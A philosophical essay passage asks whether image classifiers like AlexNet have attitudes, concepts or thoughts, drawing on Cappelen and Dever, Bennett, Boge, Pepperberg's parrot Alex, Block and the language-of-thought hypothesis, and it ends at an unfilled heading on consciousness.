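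It is much less clear that the score involves an attitude. Someone with a credence of 0.87 in rain will probably take an umbrella, but a plain classifier does nothing with its number. It has no obvious goal either. Training lowered the loss, but the weights are fixed once training stops, and the network is not trying to lower anything. Chalmers thinks a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and aims at another, but a thermostat, unlike a plain classifier, switches on a boiler. The ostrich score involves a concept and, on a generous reading, a proposition, but whether it also involves a belief depends on what the classifier is connected to.

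### Content from training

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that researchers who want to know what an output means should spend less time looking inside the machine. They are externalists, who hold that what a word or mental state is about depends partly on its history and surroundings. In an example from Saul Kripke, someone who knows only that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist can still talk about Feynman. A chain of speakers links their use of the name to Feynman's parents naming him as a baby. Examining the speaker's brain would not reveal this link, just as examining the threads in a dollar bill would not reveal why it has value.

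Cappelen and Dever keep the general structure but remove the details that are peculiar to people, because a classifier never names anything and has no intention to use a word as other speakers do. Training takes the place of naming. In their main example, an imaginary network rates borrowers. People label old cases "high risk" or "low risk", and training adjusts the network according to how well its outputs match those labels. Because of that history, its "high risk" output is about high risk. By the same reasoning, AlexNet's ostrich output is about ostriches because people had labelled photographs of ostriches and the training loss penalised mismatches.

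The word a classifier displays matters less to what it detects than one might think. Cappelen and Dever describe a stop-sign detector that signals by blinking a red light. If the programmer privately decided that the light should indicate giraffes but left the code unchanged, it would be odd to conclude that the device had become a very bad giraffe detector.

This account explains how a classifier can be wrong. On a rival view, which Cappelen and Dever discuss, outputs have no content and are only evidence, as smoke is evidence of fire, so they can mislead people but can't be mistaken. The externalist can say that a stop-sign detector makes a mistake when it misses a slightly altered picture of a stop sign, because its output is about stop signs. Cappelen and Dever add that such pictures cast doubt on the rival view, which assumes that the detector reliably tracks stop signs and not some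 complicated pattern that usually goes with them. The same doubt affects their own view, because a critic could say that the output is about the pattern, and only the detector's training history counts against this.

The history can also be ambiguous. If a programmer mislabels three borrowers as high risk, the output might be about what the labelled cases had in common or about what the programmer meant to mark. Similarly, ImageNet's "tiger cat" label includes some tigers, so the output could mean "striped domestic cat" or "striped domestic cat or tiger". Cappelen and Dever would choose the theory of content that gives the system's users the most knowledge. This might favour the first meaning for a vet's phone app and the second for a camera in an Indian nature reserve. That is a sensible way to interpret an output, but it would be strange if what the network thought depended on who was using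 it.

Having content is not enough for thought, since the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is about Paris but does not think. Cappelen and Dever put aside the question of whether machines think, but they ask how an output could apply a property to something and commit the system to that claim. They discuss the philosopher Peter Hanks's view that applying a property to a thing means sorting it with other things that have the property. Such sorting is already correct or incorrect, so it needs no separate act of commitment. Hanks counts wasps trained to fly towards the smell of explosives as doing this. By this standard, the pigeons make judgements about trees and a classifier makes judgements about ostriches.

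Scott Soames holds a similar theory but thinks commitment is something extra, because people can imagine that a thing is red without judging that it is. A plain classifier cannot merely imagine that there is an ostrich in the picture. It produces its scores in the same way every time, so nothing in its behaviour distinguishes commitments from suppositions.

Cappelen and Dever themselves suggest that a state applies a property to a thing if the state's function is to produce judgements that guide action. A classifier's labels usually guide the actions of someone else, such as an ecologist who uses them to count birds. Cappelen and Dever allow that the function might belong to the people and the machine together, but then the thought might too.

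### The thermostat objection

A thermostat has a state that can be right or wrong about the temperature, and it acts on that state. If classifiers think by the lenient standard, thermostats seem to as well, and many people would conclude that the standard is too low. Dennett is happy to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" the room is warm enough. Chalmers says only that it has generalised attitudes, which he defines so that they do not require a mind. He also thinks that there are several notions of belief and that disputes about which one is really belief are partly verbal. Chalmers's reply is safe, but it makes the lenient view much less interesting, because people who deny that classifiers think never denied that classifiers have states like a thermostat's.

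Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, offers a better reply, which keeps most of Dennett's approach but excludes the thermostat. Bennett argues that explaining behaviour by thoughts and wants is legitimate only if it unites episodes that have nothing simpler in common, which he calls the unity condition. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. We can describe everything it does in terms of the chemical and the movement, so there is no reason to mention thoughts about food. Another animal might dig after one smell and give chase after a certain sound. On each occasion the animal could do something to get food, and no single stimulus or movement would capture that common feature.

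A classifier meets about half of Bennett's unity condition, which requires variety both in what triggers an animal's behaviour and in the behaviour itself. Photographs of ostriches share no simple pattern of pixels, so the best description of the pictures that raise the ostrich score may well have to mention ostriches, unless a texture or a background would do instead. But the response is always an increase in the same number. Bennett quotes Dennett's remark that an intentional system "of any interest" needs a great deal of complexity in its structure and processing. A classifier has that complexity, but the unity condition concerns the complexity of behaviour.

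The pigeons did not behave in varied ways in the experiment either, since all they could do was peck a key. We are willing to credit them with thoughts because pigeons elsewhere look for food in many ways. The experiment revealed a surprising ability in an animal that we already had good reason to credit with thoughts. If a classifier has the same ability, that does not give us the other evidence we have for pigeons.

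Bennett treats the justification as a matter of degree and allows that some things fall below the scale. The thermostat is one of them. A plain classifier is perhaps slightly above it, and a robot that used the same ostrich state to follow the bird, avoid its kick and look for its nest would be much higher. This can answer the thermostat objection to the lenient view, but it leaves the case for thought in a plain classifier quite weak.

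### Too many interpretations

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, applies an old problem from Quine and Donald Davidson to Chalmers's project. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit a system equally well, even if we assume it is rational. Chalmers hopes researchers will one day achieve "thought logging", a running record of an AI system's attitudes. If the facts do not single out one set of attitudes, the record will partly reflect the choices of whoever designed the logging.

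The problem also arises with a classifier. The output "ostrich" is consistent with believing that the picture shows an ostrich and wanting to label it correctly, but also with believing that it shows a crane and wanting to call cranes ostriches. With a person, one could settle the matter by watching what else they did.

If nothing could settle which of two things an animal believes, Dennett and Bennett see no need to suppose that there is a hidden fact about it. Bennett adds that more varied behaviour can narrow the choice. A monkey that gives an alarm call might want its companions to believe that there is a leopard nearby, or only to climb a tree. If it also calls when they could use the warning in some other way, that supports the first interpretation. A plain classifier has no further behaviour to observe, but Chalmers lets the interpreter also use the classifier's inner workings and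 history. These count against the perverse interpretation, because no part of the network seems to correspond to a desire to swap the names, and training rewarded the label "ostrich" for pictures of ostriches.

However, they do not exclude every alternative. All the training examples were photographs, so "here is an ostrich" and "here is a picture of an ostrich" fit the network's workings and history equally well. A pigeon, by contrast, would presumably try to perch in a tree but not in a photograph of one.

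## The view that classifiers have stand-ins for concepts

A plain classifier does so little that it is hard to tell whether it has a thought about ostriches or only the ability to label pictures of them. For cases like this, Florian Boge proposes in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024) that neural networks have functional concept proxies. Boge wants to avoid both the view that the networks are nothing but statistics and the view that they have concepts as people do.

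### What makes something a proxy

Boge starts from the everyday sense of "proxy", in which someone who votes for an absent colleague at a meeting is the colleague's proxy, but only at that meeting. One thing is a proxy for another, relative to a set of contexts, if it fills the same roles in every context in the set but not in at least one context outside it. For concepts, the contexts are cognitive tasks, such as sorting things into classes, and the roles are causal. The concept of a dog, for example, causes people to say "dog" when they see one and to infer that it might obey if they say "sit".

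In Boge's full definition, a structure *x* is a functional concept proxy for a concept *y*, relative to a set of tasks *T*, if and only if *x* fills all the causal roles of *y* in every task in *T* and fails to do so in at least one task outside *T*. Boge takes a concept to be a fairly stable but revisable mental representation that explains some of its owner's cognitive abilities and successful behaviour.

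AlexNet's ostrich direction seems to be a stand-in for the concept of an ostrich. In labeling ordinary photographs, it does roughly what the concept does for a person with the same job, which is to lead from the picture to the word. But the direction is no use for working out whether an unseen animal has feathers, given that it is an ostrich.

The definition is deliberately broad. A referee asked whether an automatic door with an electric eye has a proxy for a person, and Boge answered that it presumably does, because its designers built one in. Boge thinks trained networks are special because they develop proxies that nobody built in, such as the units that respond to beds, which Bau and colleagues found in networks trained only to name scenes.

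To show that such units have a causal role, Boge points to image generators in which Bau and colleagues switched off units and objects disappeared from the pictures. Boge likens this to Alzheimer's disease, in which patients who can't name an object also tend to fail with that object when they sort things or give definitions. This suggests that they have lost one thing that all these tasks rely on. Unlike the patients, the generators have no second task, such as defining the missing object, in which anyone could look for the same loss.

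### The parrot's answers

Boge borrows a modest account of concepts, meant to cover animals as well as people, because a very demanding one would settle the question by definition. If concepts required language, for instance, networks would obviously lack them.

Part of this view comes from Camp's *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), which requires that conceptual abilities recombine systematically. Camp imagines a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third dog always as a threat. The first dog plausibly has separate representations of the two other dogs, of hunting partners and of threats, and can combine them in different ways. Camp's account also requires stimulus independence, the ability to use a representation when nothing present triggers it. Many animals have some stimulus independence, since they can represent a distant place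 and reach it by a new route.

The other part comes from Newen and Bartels (2007), in *Animal minds and the possession of concepts*, who drew on studies of Alex, an African Grey parrot that had learned English labels for more than 80 objects. Pepperberg (1987), in *Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)*, showed Alex pairs of objects and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?" The right answer was one of three categories, "color", "shape" or "mah-mah" (Alex's word for matter). For a green wooden triangle and a green wooden square, the answer to "What's different?" would be "shape". With unfamiliar objects, Alex was right in 96 of 113 trials, or 85 per cent, whereas picking one of the three words at random would have given about 33 per cent. In other tests, Alex saw a single object, such as a round green one, and had to answer "What color?"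 or "What shape?"

Alex gave different answers to the same sight, so the sight alone can't have determined them. Newen and Bartels derive two conditions from this, and *Conceptuality as a demarcation criterion for knowledge-that versus knowledge-how* restates them for the concept of red. First, something besides the visible redness must determine whether the animal attends to an object's redness or to another property, as the spoken question did for Alex. Second, the animal must represent red as a colour, not just as a cue for some response.

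Together, these conditions require what Newen and Bartels call a "minimal semantic net". The concept of red requires a contrasting colour, such as green, and two contrasting properties from another dimension, such as round and square. Each colour must combine with each shape, but the two colours can't combine with each other, nor can the two shapes. The smallest net therefore has four members and allows four combinations.

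This is weaker than the independence Camp requires, because a spoken question is also a stimulus and the objects were in front of Alex throughout. But Pepperberg did not count phrases such as "I want X" as answers, because there was evidence that they were real requests for other things. A parrot that asks for something that isn't in front of it comes closer to meeting Camp's requirement.

### Whether a classifier has the net for "ostrich"

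A semantic net for "ostrich" would need a contrasting kind of animal, such as a crane, and two contrasting properties on an independent dimension, such as standing and sitting. AlexNet contrasts "ostrich" with 999 other labels, but its list of labels is not a dimension in Newen and Bartels's sense. In Alex's net, "green" competes with "red" but not with "round", whereas softmax makes every label in AlexNet compete with every other, whether or not the things they name exclude each other. If "bird" were added to the list, a rise in its score would lower the probability of "ostrich", even though every ostrich is a bird.

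A second dimension might exist further inside the network. As Buckner reported, properties such as position are easiest to read from the deepest layers, and posture might be there too. Suppose that a layer has two units. The first is 1 for ostriches and 0 for cranes, and the second is 1 for standing birds and 0 for sitting ones. The four combinations are represented as (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which is the structure of a minimal net. But if the ostrich score is ten times the first activation plus zero times the second, standing and sitting ostriches get the same score, so the classifier doesn't use the information about posture that the layer contains.

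Engineers could add a second final layer that labels posture. The network would then classify the same bird on two dimensions, but it would give both answers every time, and a person would choose which one to read. Alex had to make that choice himself, guided by the question. Systems that take a question with a picture, which are now common, also make that choice internally. Boge expected such systems to make the claim that networks have concepts much easier to defend. A plain classifier fails the first of Newen and Bartels's conditions outright and meets the second only in part.

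A later version of the account is slightly more favourable to classifiers. In *Concepts are specifically structured and handled mental files*, Marchi and Newen (2024) say that a child who has only begun to generalise a toy car's colour and texture does not yet have the concept of a car. The child must also recognise the cluster of properties typical of cars, tell cars from a wide range of other things, and allow for differences among cars. A good classifier does much of this. However, Marchi and Newen think crediting someone with a concept is only worthwhile if it helps to predict flexible, systematic behaviour towards the things the concept covers, and a plain classifier's only behaviour is to produce scores.

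Boge also thinks concepts must be able to grow. Biology students may start a course on epigenetics knowing only that the word sounds like "genetics", and then connect it with one finding after another. Boge doubts that training a network to minimise one fixed loss can produce this kind of growth. The common practice of transfer learning, which Freiesleben (2023) describes in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts somewhat against this. Engineers take parts of a trained network and adapt them to a new task, often with few new examples, so a layer that helped to label ostriches can acquire new connections. But the engineers choose the new task, whereas students often make connections that nobody planned.

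### Smudges and ellipses

Besides missing connections, Boge finds some that should not be there. In the generators that Bau and colleagues studied, certain units sometimes caused greyish-violet smudges or vertical bars in the pictures. Boge argues that nobody who understood what a bed is would connect it with a smudge. If smudges are as meaningful to the network as beds, perhaps nothing is meaningful to it, and it has only learned which pixels tend to go together.

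This argument is weaker than it looks. A child's painting of a bed may have smudges because the child has a clumsy hand, rather than a confused idea of beds. Bau and colleagues improved the pictures by switching off the units that produced the smudges, which suggests that the smudges were separable from whatever produced the furniture. Classifiers also don't draw anything, so it is unclear how much the smudges reveal about them.

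Boge's other argument applies to classifiers directly. In a hypothetical case, the only round things Alex has ever seen are perfect circles. He recognises a yellow ellipse as round, but fails when someone slightly changes its proportions and darkens the yellow. Boge thinks we should conclude that Alex has only grouped some stimuli together and has no concept of roundness. Networks have similar "blind spots", which are images that lie far from the training images in activation space, although people recognise them easily and the network labels them correctly. Small shifts and rescalings of the pixel values are enough to turn these images into adversarial examples, even for a network trained against such attacks.

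One could reply that the network has a concept that is alien to us. Boge finds this contrived, since nobody would say that a police officer had an alien concept of a fugitive who got past by putting on a tiny bit of make-up. But the comparison assumes that a change is small for the network because it is small for people. A change that people can barely see may be large for a network that relies on fine texture. Misclassifying slightly altered images shows that the network does not group images as people do, but it does not show that the network has no concepts.

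### Properties that people have no concept of

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Researchers use his name for networks that succeed by relying on cues that fail elsewhere. Boge's converse worry, the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", is that a network may rely on properties that are real, widespread and useful for prediction, but that people have no concept of. Scientists would then have correct predictions without understanding why they were correct.

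Boge uses two experiments from physics to make this view plausible. Chang and colleagues trained a network to detect a new particle in simulated collisions. When they reweighted the data so that the particle's mass no longer helped to identify it, the network did no better than guessing. In a second simulation, they also had to remove information about the angles of the scattered particles to get this result. The network had evidently been using these quantities, although it had to compute them from others. Iten and colleagues trained a network to predict the motion of a pendulum and forced all its information through three units. One unit tracked the damping of the swing, another tracked the spring constant in the physicists' equation, and the third was barely active. Iten and colleagues could see this because they already knew which two quantities to plot the activations against, and they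 could not have made such a plot for a quantity that no physicist had thought of.

Such cases are hard to fit to Boge's definition, which requires a proxy to fill the causal roles of a concept. Nobody has the concept in these cases, so the proxy stands in for something that does not exist yet. Boge seems to mean a concept that scientists could form, as they eventually formed the concept of spin. That is a reasonable fix, but it means that a proxy can do more than any existing concept does. Boge accepts this, noting that proxies differ from concepts but are not generally inferior to them.

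### Estimating how likely a label is

Freiesleben starts from a more sober description, on which a classifier estimates the probability of a label given an image. The loss explains why. Suppose that many photographs of a distant bird in haze are identical, pixel for pixel, and that people labelled 80 per cent of them "ostrich" and the rest "crane". If the network gives "ostrich" the probability $q$ and "crane" the remainder, its average loss on these photographs is

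$$L(q) = -0.8 \ln q - 0.2 \ln (1-q)$$

The expected loss is 0.526 when $q$ is 0.7, 0.500 when it is 0.8 and 0.545 when it is 0.9. Its slope, $-0.8/q + 0.2/(1-q)$, is zero when $q$ is 0.8. The loss is therefore lowest when the output equals the proportion of such photographs that people labelled "ostrich", and one can work this out without mentioning concepts.

No theorem guarantees that training gets close to this optimum, but Freiesleben thinks the practical success of networks shows that it often does. The optimum is also undefined for images that have no chance of occurring in the data, and some adversarial examples may be such images. A network that mislabels one of them has not failed at the task it learned, so its error counts against it less than the police officer's does.

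The statistical description covers what a classifier computes but not how. Real photographs are almost never identical, so a network can't simply count the labels given to each one. It has to treat some different photographs as alike, and concepts are one way of doing that. Freiesleben considers a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It could use their shapes, or cues that people also use, such as shoelaces. It could also use a texture typical of sweaters but ignored by people, or a background that happens to appear with sweaters in the training set.

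Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, and concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. For example, one study found that the colour red influences whether a network labels something a fire engine. Work on adversarial examples found that networks also rely on patterns that people don't use but that predict the right label in ordinary photographs. Freiesleben speculates that useful non-human concepts outnumber useful human ones, and is willing to count as successful non-human concepts what Boge considers failed concepts.

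Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that discussions of networks conflate two meanings of "representation". In the functional sense, an inner pattern is a representation if it has identifiable effects on behaviour or helps to achieve some goal. Duede thinks it trivial that networks have these. In the relational sense, a model represents something if the model's features correspond to features of the thing. Nearly every variable in a simple regression equation stands for something in the world. A lattice gas model reproduces the large-scale flow of a fluid using points on a grid, but the fluid itself has no grid in it. Duede argues that networks are more like the lattice model, because their inputs and outputs stand for things in the world but there is no good general reason to think that their inner parts do.

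In one of Duede's examples, researchers studied a network that predicts a property of chemical compounds. Its first layer grouped the elements roughly as the periodic table does, and the researchers concluded that the network had learned "essential domain knowledge". Duede thinks this conclusion goes beyond the evidence, which shows only how the network transforms its data.

Boge's proxies are representations in the functional sense at most, so Duede's argument does not count against them. But his argument makes the Actually Smart Hans Problem harder to solve, because scientists can't assume that they will find the property a successful network relies on by examining its insides closely. In the pendulum network, two inner units corresponded to physical quantities, but that was a toy problem with a known answer.

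### A difference in kind or in degree

Freiesleben holds that people learn concepts to different degrees. A child may add positive numbers correctly, even in new problems, but make mistakes when one is negative. Freiesleben would say that she has partly learned the concept of addition. By Boge's definition, she also has a proxy for the adult concept relative to sums of positive numbers, because what she has fills the same roles for those sums but not for sums with negative numbers. Someone who knows ostriches only from a picture book has a proxy for a zoologist's concept of them. Since the definition requires only one failure outside *T*, most people have many proxies.

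Boge could reply that the child's representation is also a concept, because it is stable, revisable and connected with others. That seems correct, but it means that a representation can be both a proxy and a concept. To show that a classifier has *only* proxies, one therefore has to show that its representations lack these connections.

Boge partly grants that the line between concepts and proxies does not separate machines from living things. In a footnote, Boge allows that some organisms may have proxies and not concepts, and suggests that there is some case for concepts in insects but a weaker one in plants. It is hard to tell from the tree-sorting experiment alone whether the pigeons had concepts or only proxies, because each bird learned a single category and never had to sort the same slides by anything else. The case for Alex is much stronger, and by Newen and Bartels's conditions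 he had concepts. But the philosopher Robert Brandom compares parrots with thermostats, on the ground that neither can grasp the inferences that connect concepts. If Brandom is right, Alex had at most proxies. *What Frege asked Alex the Parrot* (2020) argues against Brandom's comparison.

Most of the abilities in the modest account come in degrees, since an animal can have more or fewer dimensions to sort things by and more or fewer connections between them. But a plain classifier can answer only one question about a picture, no matter how accurate it becomes. This looks like a difference in kind between the classifier and Alex, although it arises because the classifier lacks the net of connections, not because of how a proxy is defined. Engineers can remove much of the difference by giving the network an input for questions.

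All of this assumes that having a concept means being able to do certain things. The philosopher Quilty-Dunn rejects that assumption, and with it the requirement of stimulus independence. On this view, concepts are a certain kind of representation, and a mind could in principle have them without any particular ability to use them. The ostrich direction could then be a concept even though it is useless in other tasks. To decide whether it is one, we would have to ask what kind of representation it is, as Ned Block does when he separates perception from thought.

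## The view that recognition is perception and not thought

In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, Block (2023) argues that seeing and thinking use different kinds of mental representation, and that creatures can sort what they see into categories without using concepts. If so, recognising an ostrich is different from having a thought about it. Block's evidence comes from people and other animals, and nearly all of it concerns vision. Block sometimes draws conclusions about robots too, but with less confidence. The evidence does not cover image classifiers, though it is tempting to extend the argument to them because a plain classifier only does recognition.

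### Three differences between seeing and thinking

Block holds that perception is by nature non-propositional, iconic and non-conceptual, while thought need not be any of these. A representation is propositional, in Block's sense, if it can serve as a premise or a conclusion in reasoning. Someone who knows that the bird behind a fence is an ostrich or a crane, and learns that it is not a crane, can conclude that it is an ostrich. The premises contain an "or" and a "not", and Block argues that vision can supply neither. People can see a patch as purple, which lies between red and blue, but they can't see it as being either plain red or plain blue. They can see a patch as red and work out that it isn't blue, but they can't see it as not blue. In visual search experiments, a circle with a line through it stands out at once among plain circles, while people have to search for a plain circle among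 circles with lines. Block infers that vision represents the line but not the absence of a line.

A classifier's output also lacks "or" and "not". If ostrich and crane both get 0.5, the output is more like purple than like "ostrich or crane", and a low score for ostrich is not a separate representation of "not an ostrich". A person who reads the scores can add 0.87 for ostrich to 0.12 for crane and conclude that the right label is almost certainly one or the other. But the network has no general operation for joining any two contents with "or" and using the result in further reasoning. *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts*, a reply to Block, objects that the lack of "or" and "not" would not show that perception lacks concepts. A perception could contain the concept *red* without containing *or*, just as the sentence "that is red" does.

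Block calls a representation "iconic" when differences in it mirror differences in the thing it represents, degree by degree. In a mercury thermometer, a slightly warmer day makes the column slightly taller. A classifier's first layer fits this description well. The kernel that gave 450 for the edge of the ostrich's neck would give 225 if the contrast between neck and sky were half as great.

Categories are a harder case, for animals as well as networks. In *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization*, Gross notes that Block thinks people see faces as faces. Gross objects that one thing can't be more of a face than another, so it is unclear what the degrees would be. Beck makes much the same objection in a review of Block's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Gross suggests that the strength of such a state might reflect confidence instead. Likewise, a classifier's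 ostrich score of 0.87 doesn't measure how much of an ostrich the bird is.

A system with all three properties might still not see anything, since Block regards them as necessary for perception but not sufficient. Hallucinations have them too. Block also thinks that "perception" probably names a natural kind, as "water" does, so something that did the same job by different means might not count. In one of Block's examples, a robot treats its camera's pixel readings as premises and infers what caused them. Block would say that this robot forms thoughts from light without seeing. A plain classifier differs from the robot because it uses nothing as a premise, but it may not perceive either. Block's account therefore gives a better reason to deny that a classifier thinks than to claim that it sees.

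Whether perception is non-conceptual depends on what a concept is. Block defines a concept as an element of a representation whose function is to take part in reasoning, deciding and other propositional thought. Block therefore rejects Quilty-Dunn's view that a stored symbol could be a concept whatever its owner can do with it, arguing that a symbol needs a function to mean what it does. Block's definition almost trivially excludes AlexNet's ostrich direction, because AlexNet does no reasoning. But evidence is needed to show that a creature that does reason can also have perceptual categories that are not concepts, and Block looks for it in infants.

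### Infants' colour categories

Infants of four to six months can tell colours apart nearly as well as adults. They look towards a coloured disc when it appears on a background of another colour. Franklin and colleagues found that four-month-olds did this faster when one colour was blue and the other green than when both were shades of the same colour, even though the two colours in each pair were equally far apart on a standard measure of colour difference. Skelton and colleagues showed infants of four to six months one colour until they lost interest, then switched to another, and found that they group colours into five categories, roughly red, yellow, green, blue and purple.

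Yet infants seem not to use these categories when they form expectations. Teresa Wilcox showed infants an object going behind a screen too narrow to hide two objects, then an object coming out the other side. At seven and a half months, infants looked longer, which researchers take as a sign of surprise, when a duck went in and a truck came out. When a red ball went in and a green ball came out, they did not look longer until they were eleven and a half months old. Block concludes that younger infants see the ball as red and then as green without normally using a concept of either colour. He says "normally" because training changes the result. After watching three rounds of demonstrations in which a red cup poured salt and a green cup pounded a peg, even seven-and-a-half-month-olds looked longer when the ball changed colour.

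*Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts* disputes both parts of this argument. The experiments on loss of interest test memory as well as perception, since the infant has to compare the new colour with one that has gone. The quicker eye movements do concern perception, but they may not show that infants represent categories, because perception might just be biased towards a few typical shades. Suppose shades lie on a scale from 0 to 10, with a typical blue at 2 and a typical green at 8, and vision shifts every shade a quarter of the way towards the nearer of the two. Shades at 3 and 4 then appear at 2.75 and 3.5, which are 0.75 apart. Shades at 4.5 and 5.5 appear at 3.875 and 6.125, which are 2.25 apart. The same difference looks three times as large across the boundary between blue and green, although nothing in the system represents blue or green in general.

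An experiment by Kaldy and Blaser, which Block does not mention, challenges the other part of the argument. They first found a colour change and a shape change that attracted nine-month-olds' gaze equally. A new group of nine-month-olds then saw an object go behind a screen for two seconds. They looked longer if it had changed in either way when it reappeared, and the effect lasted for more trials with colour than with shape. Infants may notice colours all along but treat many colour changes as unimportant because they have learned that things look different in shadow. Beck adds that infants who lacked colour concepts could hardly acquire them in two or three training sessions.

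Kaldy and Blaser's result seriously weakens the case that infants don't use colour concepts. It doesn't show that they do, because infants might form expectations without concepts. The reply to Block sets this possibility aside for the sake of argument.

A classifier is in some ways a clearer example of sorting without concepts than an infant is. In the reply to Block, a representation of a category is explicit only if it represents the category and nothing more specific. The word "green" meets this condition, but the part of a photograph that shows green grass does not, because it also shows an exact shade. AlexNet's ostrich score meets it too, if the score is about ostriches at all. An infant might have a concept of red that it fails to use, but AlexNet cannot have an unused concept of ostriches, because it has no reasoning in which to use one. So categorising without concepts in Block's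 sense is possible, though this does not show that infants or adults do it.

Block does discuss networks when describing a study in which people and baboons had to find the odd one out among six four-sided shapes. A model based on symbolic rules predicted the choices of French adults, French kindergarteners and Himba people who had not been to school. A convolutional network best predicted the baboons' choices. This suggests that the way some animals handle shapes is closer to a network's than to human thought, but the task was geometrical, so it provides little evidence about how baboons recognise other animals.

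### Stricter tests for thought

Gareth Evans's generality constraint requires that whoever can think "*a* is F" and "*b* is G" can also think "*a* is G" and "*b* is F". A classifier scores every label for every picture, so it can pair either of two pictures with "crane" or "ostrich". This resembles the recombination Evans requires, but once the second picture has replaced the first, nothing in the network represents the first, and the network can't consider whether the bird in it was a crane after all. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (2021) describes object-labelling networks as "largely tethered to the sensory input", whereas people can keep in mind an object that has gone out of sight. Block adds that recombination is not enough for thought. An infant who can see a red square above a blue circle can also see a blue square above a red circle, but this doesn't by itself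 make the colours available for reasoning.

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town*, defend the hypothesis that much of the mind uses a language of thought, a system of inner symbols that combine somewhat as words do. They list six marks of such a system:

- **Discrete constituents.** One can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave the other parts as they were. In a picture of a pink square, the part that shows the colour also shows the shape.
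- **Role-filler independence.** "John" is the same symbol in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", although John's role changes.
- **Predicate-argument structure.** One part picks out a subject and another applies something to it, as in "John smokes".
- **Logical operators.** The system has symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
- **Inferential promiscuity.** The system can use its representations in inference automatically, without help from a spoken language.
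- **Abstract conceptual content.** A symbol can stand for bottles without standing for any particular shape or colour of bottle.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think that many of these marks, perhaps all, are not strictly necessary. They expect the marks to occur together, so finding some in a mind makes the others more likely.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea regards concepts as an interface between special-purpose systems, such as those for vision, and deliberate thinking. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly defines a concept as a representation that can recombine with others in deliberate thought, so not every category in the mind is a concept. For example, English speakers hear "r" and "l" as different sounds, but many have never had a thought about either. A concept also gives access to several kinds of stored information, including typical features,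 remembered examples and rough theories. Children reliably judge that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it has come to look and behave like a cat. A child shown only a photograph would presumably call the animal a cat, as a classifier would. But a child who learns the animal's history can overrule that first impression, while a plain classifier has no input for the history.

Davidson set a higher standard, arguing that nobody can have beliefs without understanding that a belief may be false, and that this understanding requires language. In one of his examples, a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket finds the pocket empty and is surprised, because he realises his belief was false. Errors change a classifier only during training, and nothing in the finished network represents an earlier output as mistaken.

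| Criterion | What it requires | What a bare classifier supplies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans's generality constraint | Thoughts about *a* and *b* whose predicates can be exchanged | A score for every label on the current picture, and nothing that stands for an earlier picture | Fails |
| Discrete constituents | Separable parts within a larger representation | A separate score for each label, but no larger structure that they build | Meets in part |
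| Role-filler independence | Parts that stay the same when their roles change | One fixed role for each label | Fails |
| Predicate-argument structure | One part for the subject and another for what applies to it | A label with no subject | Fails |
| Logical operators | Symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if" | Weighted sums, rectification, pooling and softmax | Fails |
| Inferential promiscuity | Representations that inference can use freely | Scores that lead to no further step | Fails |
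| Abstract conceptual content | A symbol for a category without specific details | One score for ostriches of every size and pose | Meets, if the score is about ostriches |
| Shea's interface | Categories that deliberate thinking can take up and recombine | Recognition, with no deliberation | Fails |
| Davidson's grasp of error | Understanding that one's beliefs can be false | A loss that another program computes during training | Fails |

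A classifier's hidden layers may have more structure than its output, but that structure can affect the output only by raising or lowering a score. Abstract content in an unfamiliar animal might hint that the animal also has the other marks of thought, but anyone can check a classifier's architecture for those marks directly.

### A label without a subject

The output "ostrich, 0.87" could mean that something is an ostrich, even though it has no counterpart to the word "that" in "that is an ostrich", which stands for the bird. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues note that even a very simple network could represent "John smokes" with a single node that has no parts, and Block allows that the letter *p* could represent the proposition that grass is green. Similarly, a ship might fly a plain flag to report fever on board, although no part of the flag stands for the ship. The flag is about that ship because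 it flies from that ship's mast, and the ostrich score could be about a particular picture because that picture produced it.

The network's output may not attribute anything definite to the picture. Suppose one photograph shows a single distant bird that might be an ostrich or a crane, and another clearly shows an ostrich beside a crane. The network might give 0.5 to each label in both cases, so its output would not distinguish one bird of uncertain kind from two birds of known kinds.

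Softmax causes part of this problem because it makes the scores sum to 1. Engineers can instead give each label its own yes-or-no score, so that the clear photograph gets 0.99 for both birds and the hazy one gets 0.5 for both. But if they also add the labels "standing" and "sitting", a photograph of a standing ostrich and a sitting crane would score high on all four labels, and so would one of a sitting ostrich and a standing crane. To distinguish these two photographs, the output would need a subject that represents each bird, with both a kind and a posture attached.

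At most, "ostrich, 0.87" could mean something like "this picture is of the ostrich kind", with the whole picture as its subject. That can be right or wrong, which is enough on the lenient view but not by Block's standard. Block thinks the content of perception is more like the phrase "that red object" than like a sentence, and such a phrase can be accurate or inaccurate without being a premise from which anything follows. A program that added one to a tally of ostriches whenever the score passed 0.8 would be using the score somewhat as a premise. The classifier on its own does not judge that something is an ostrich, but a person who reads its output can.

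### Whether thought requires consciousness

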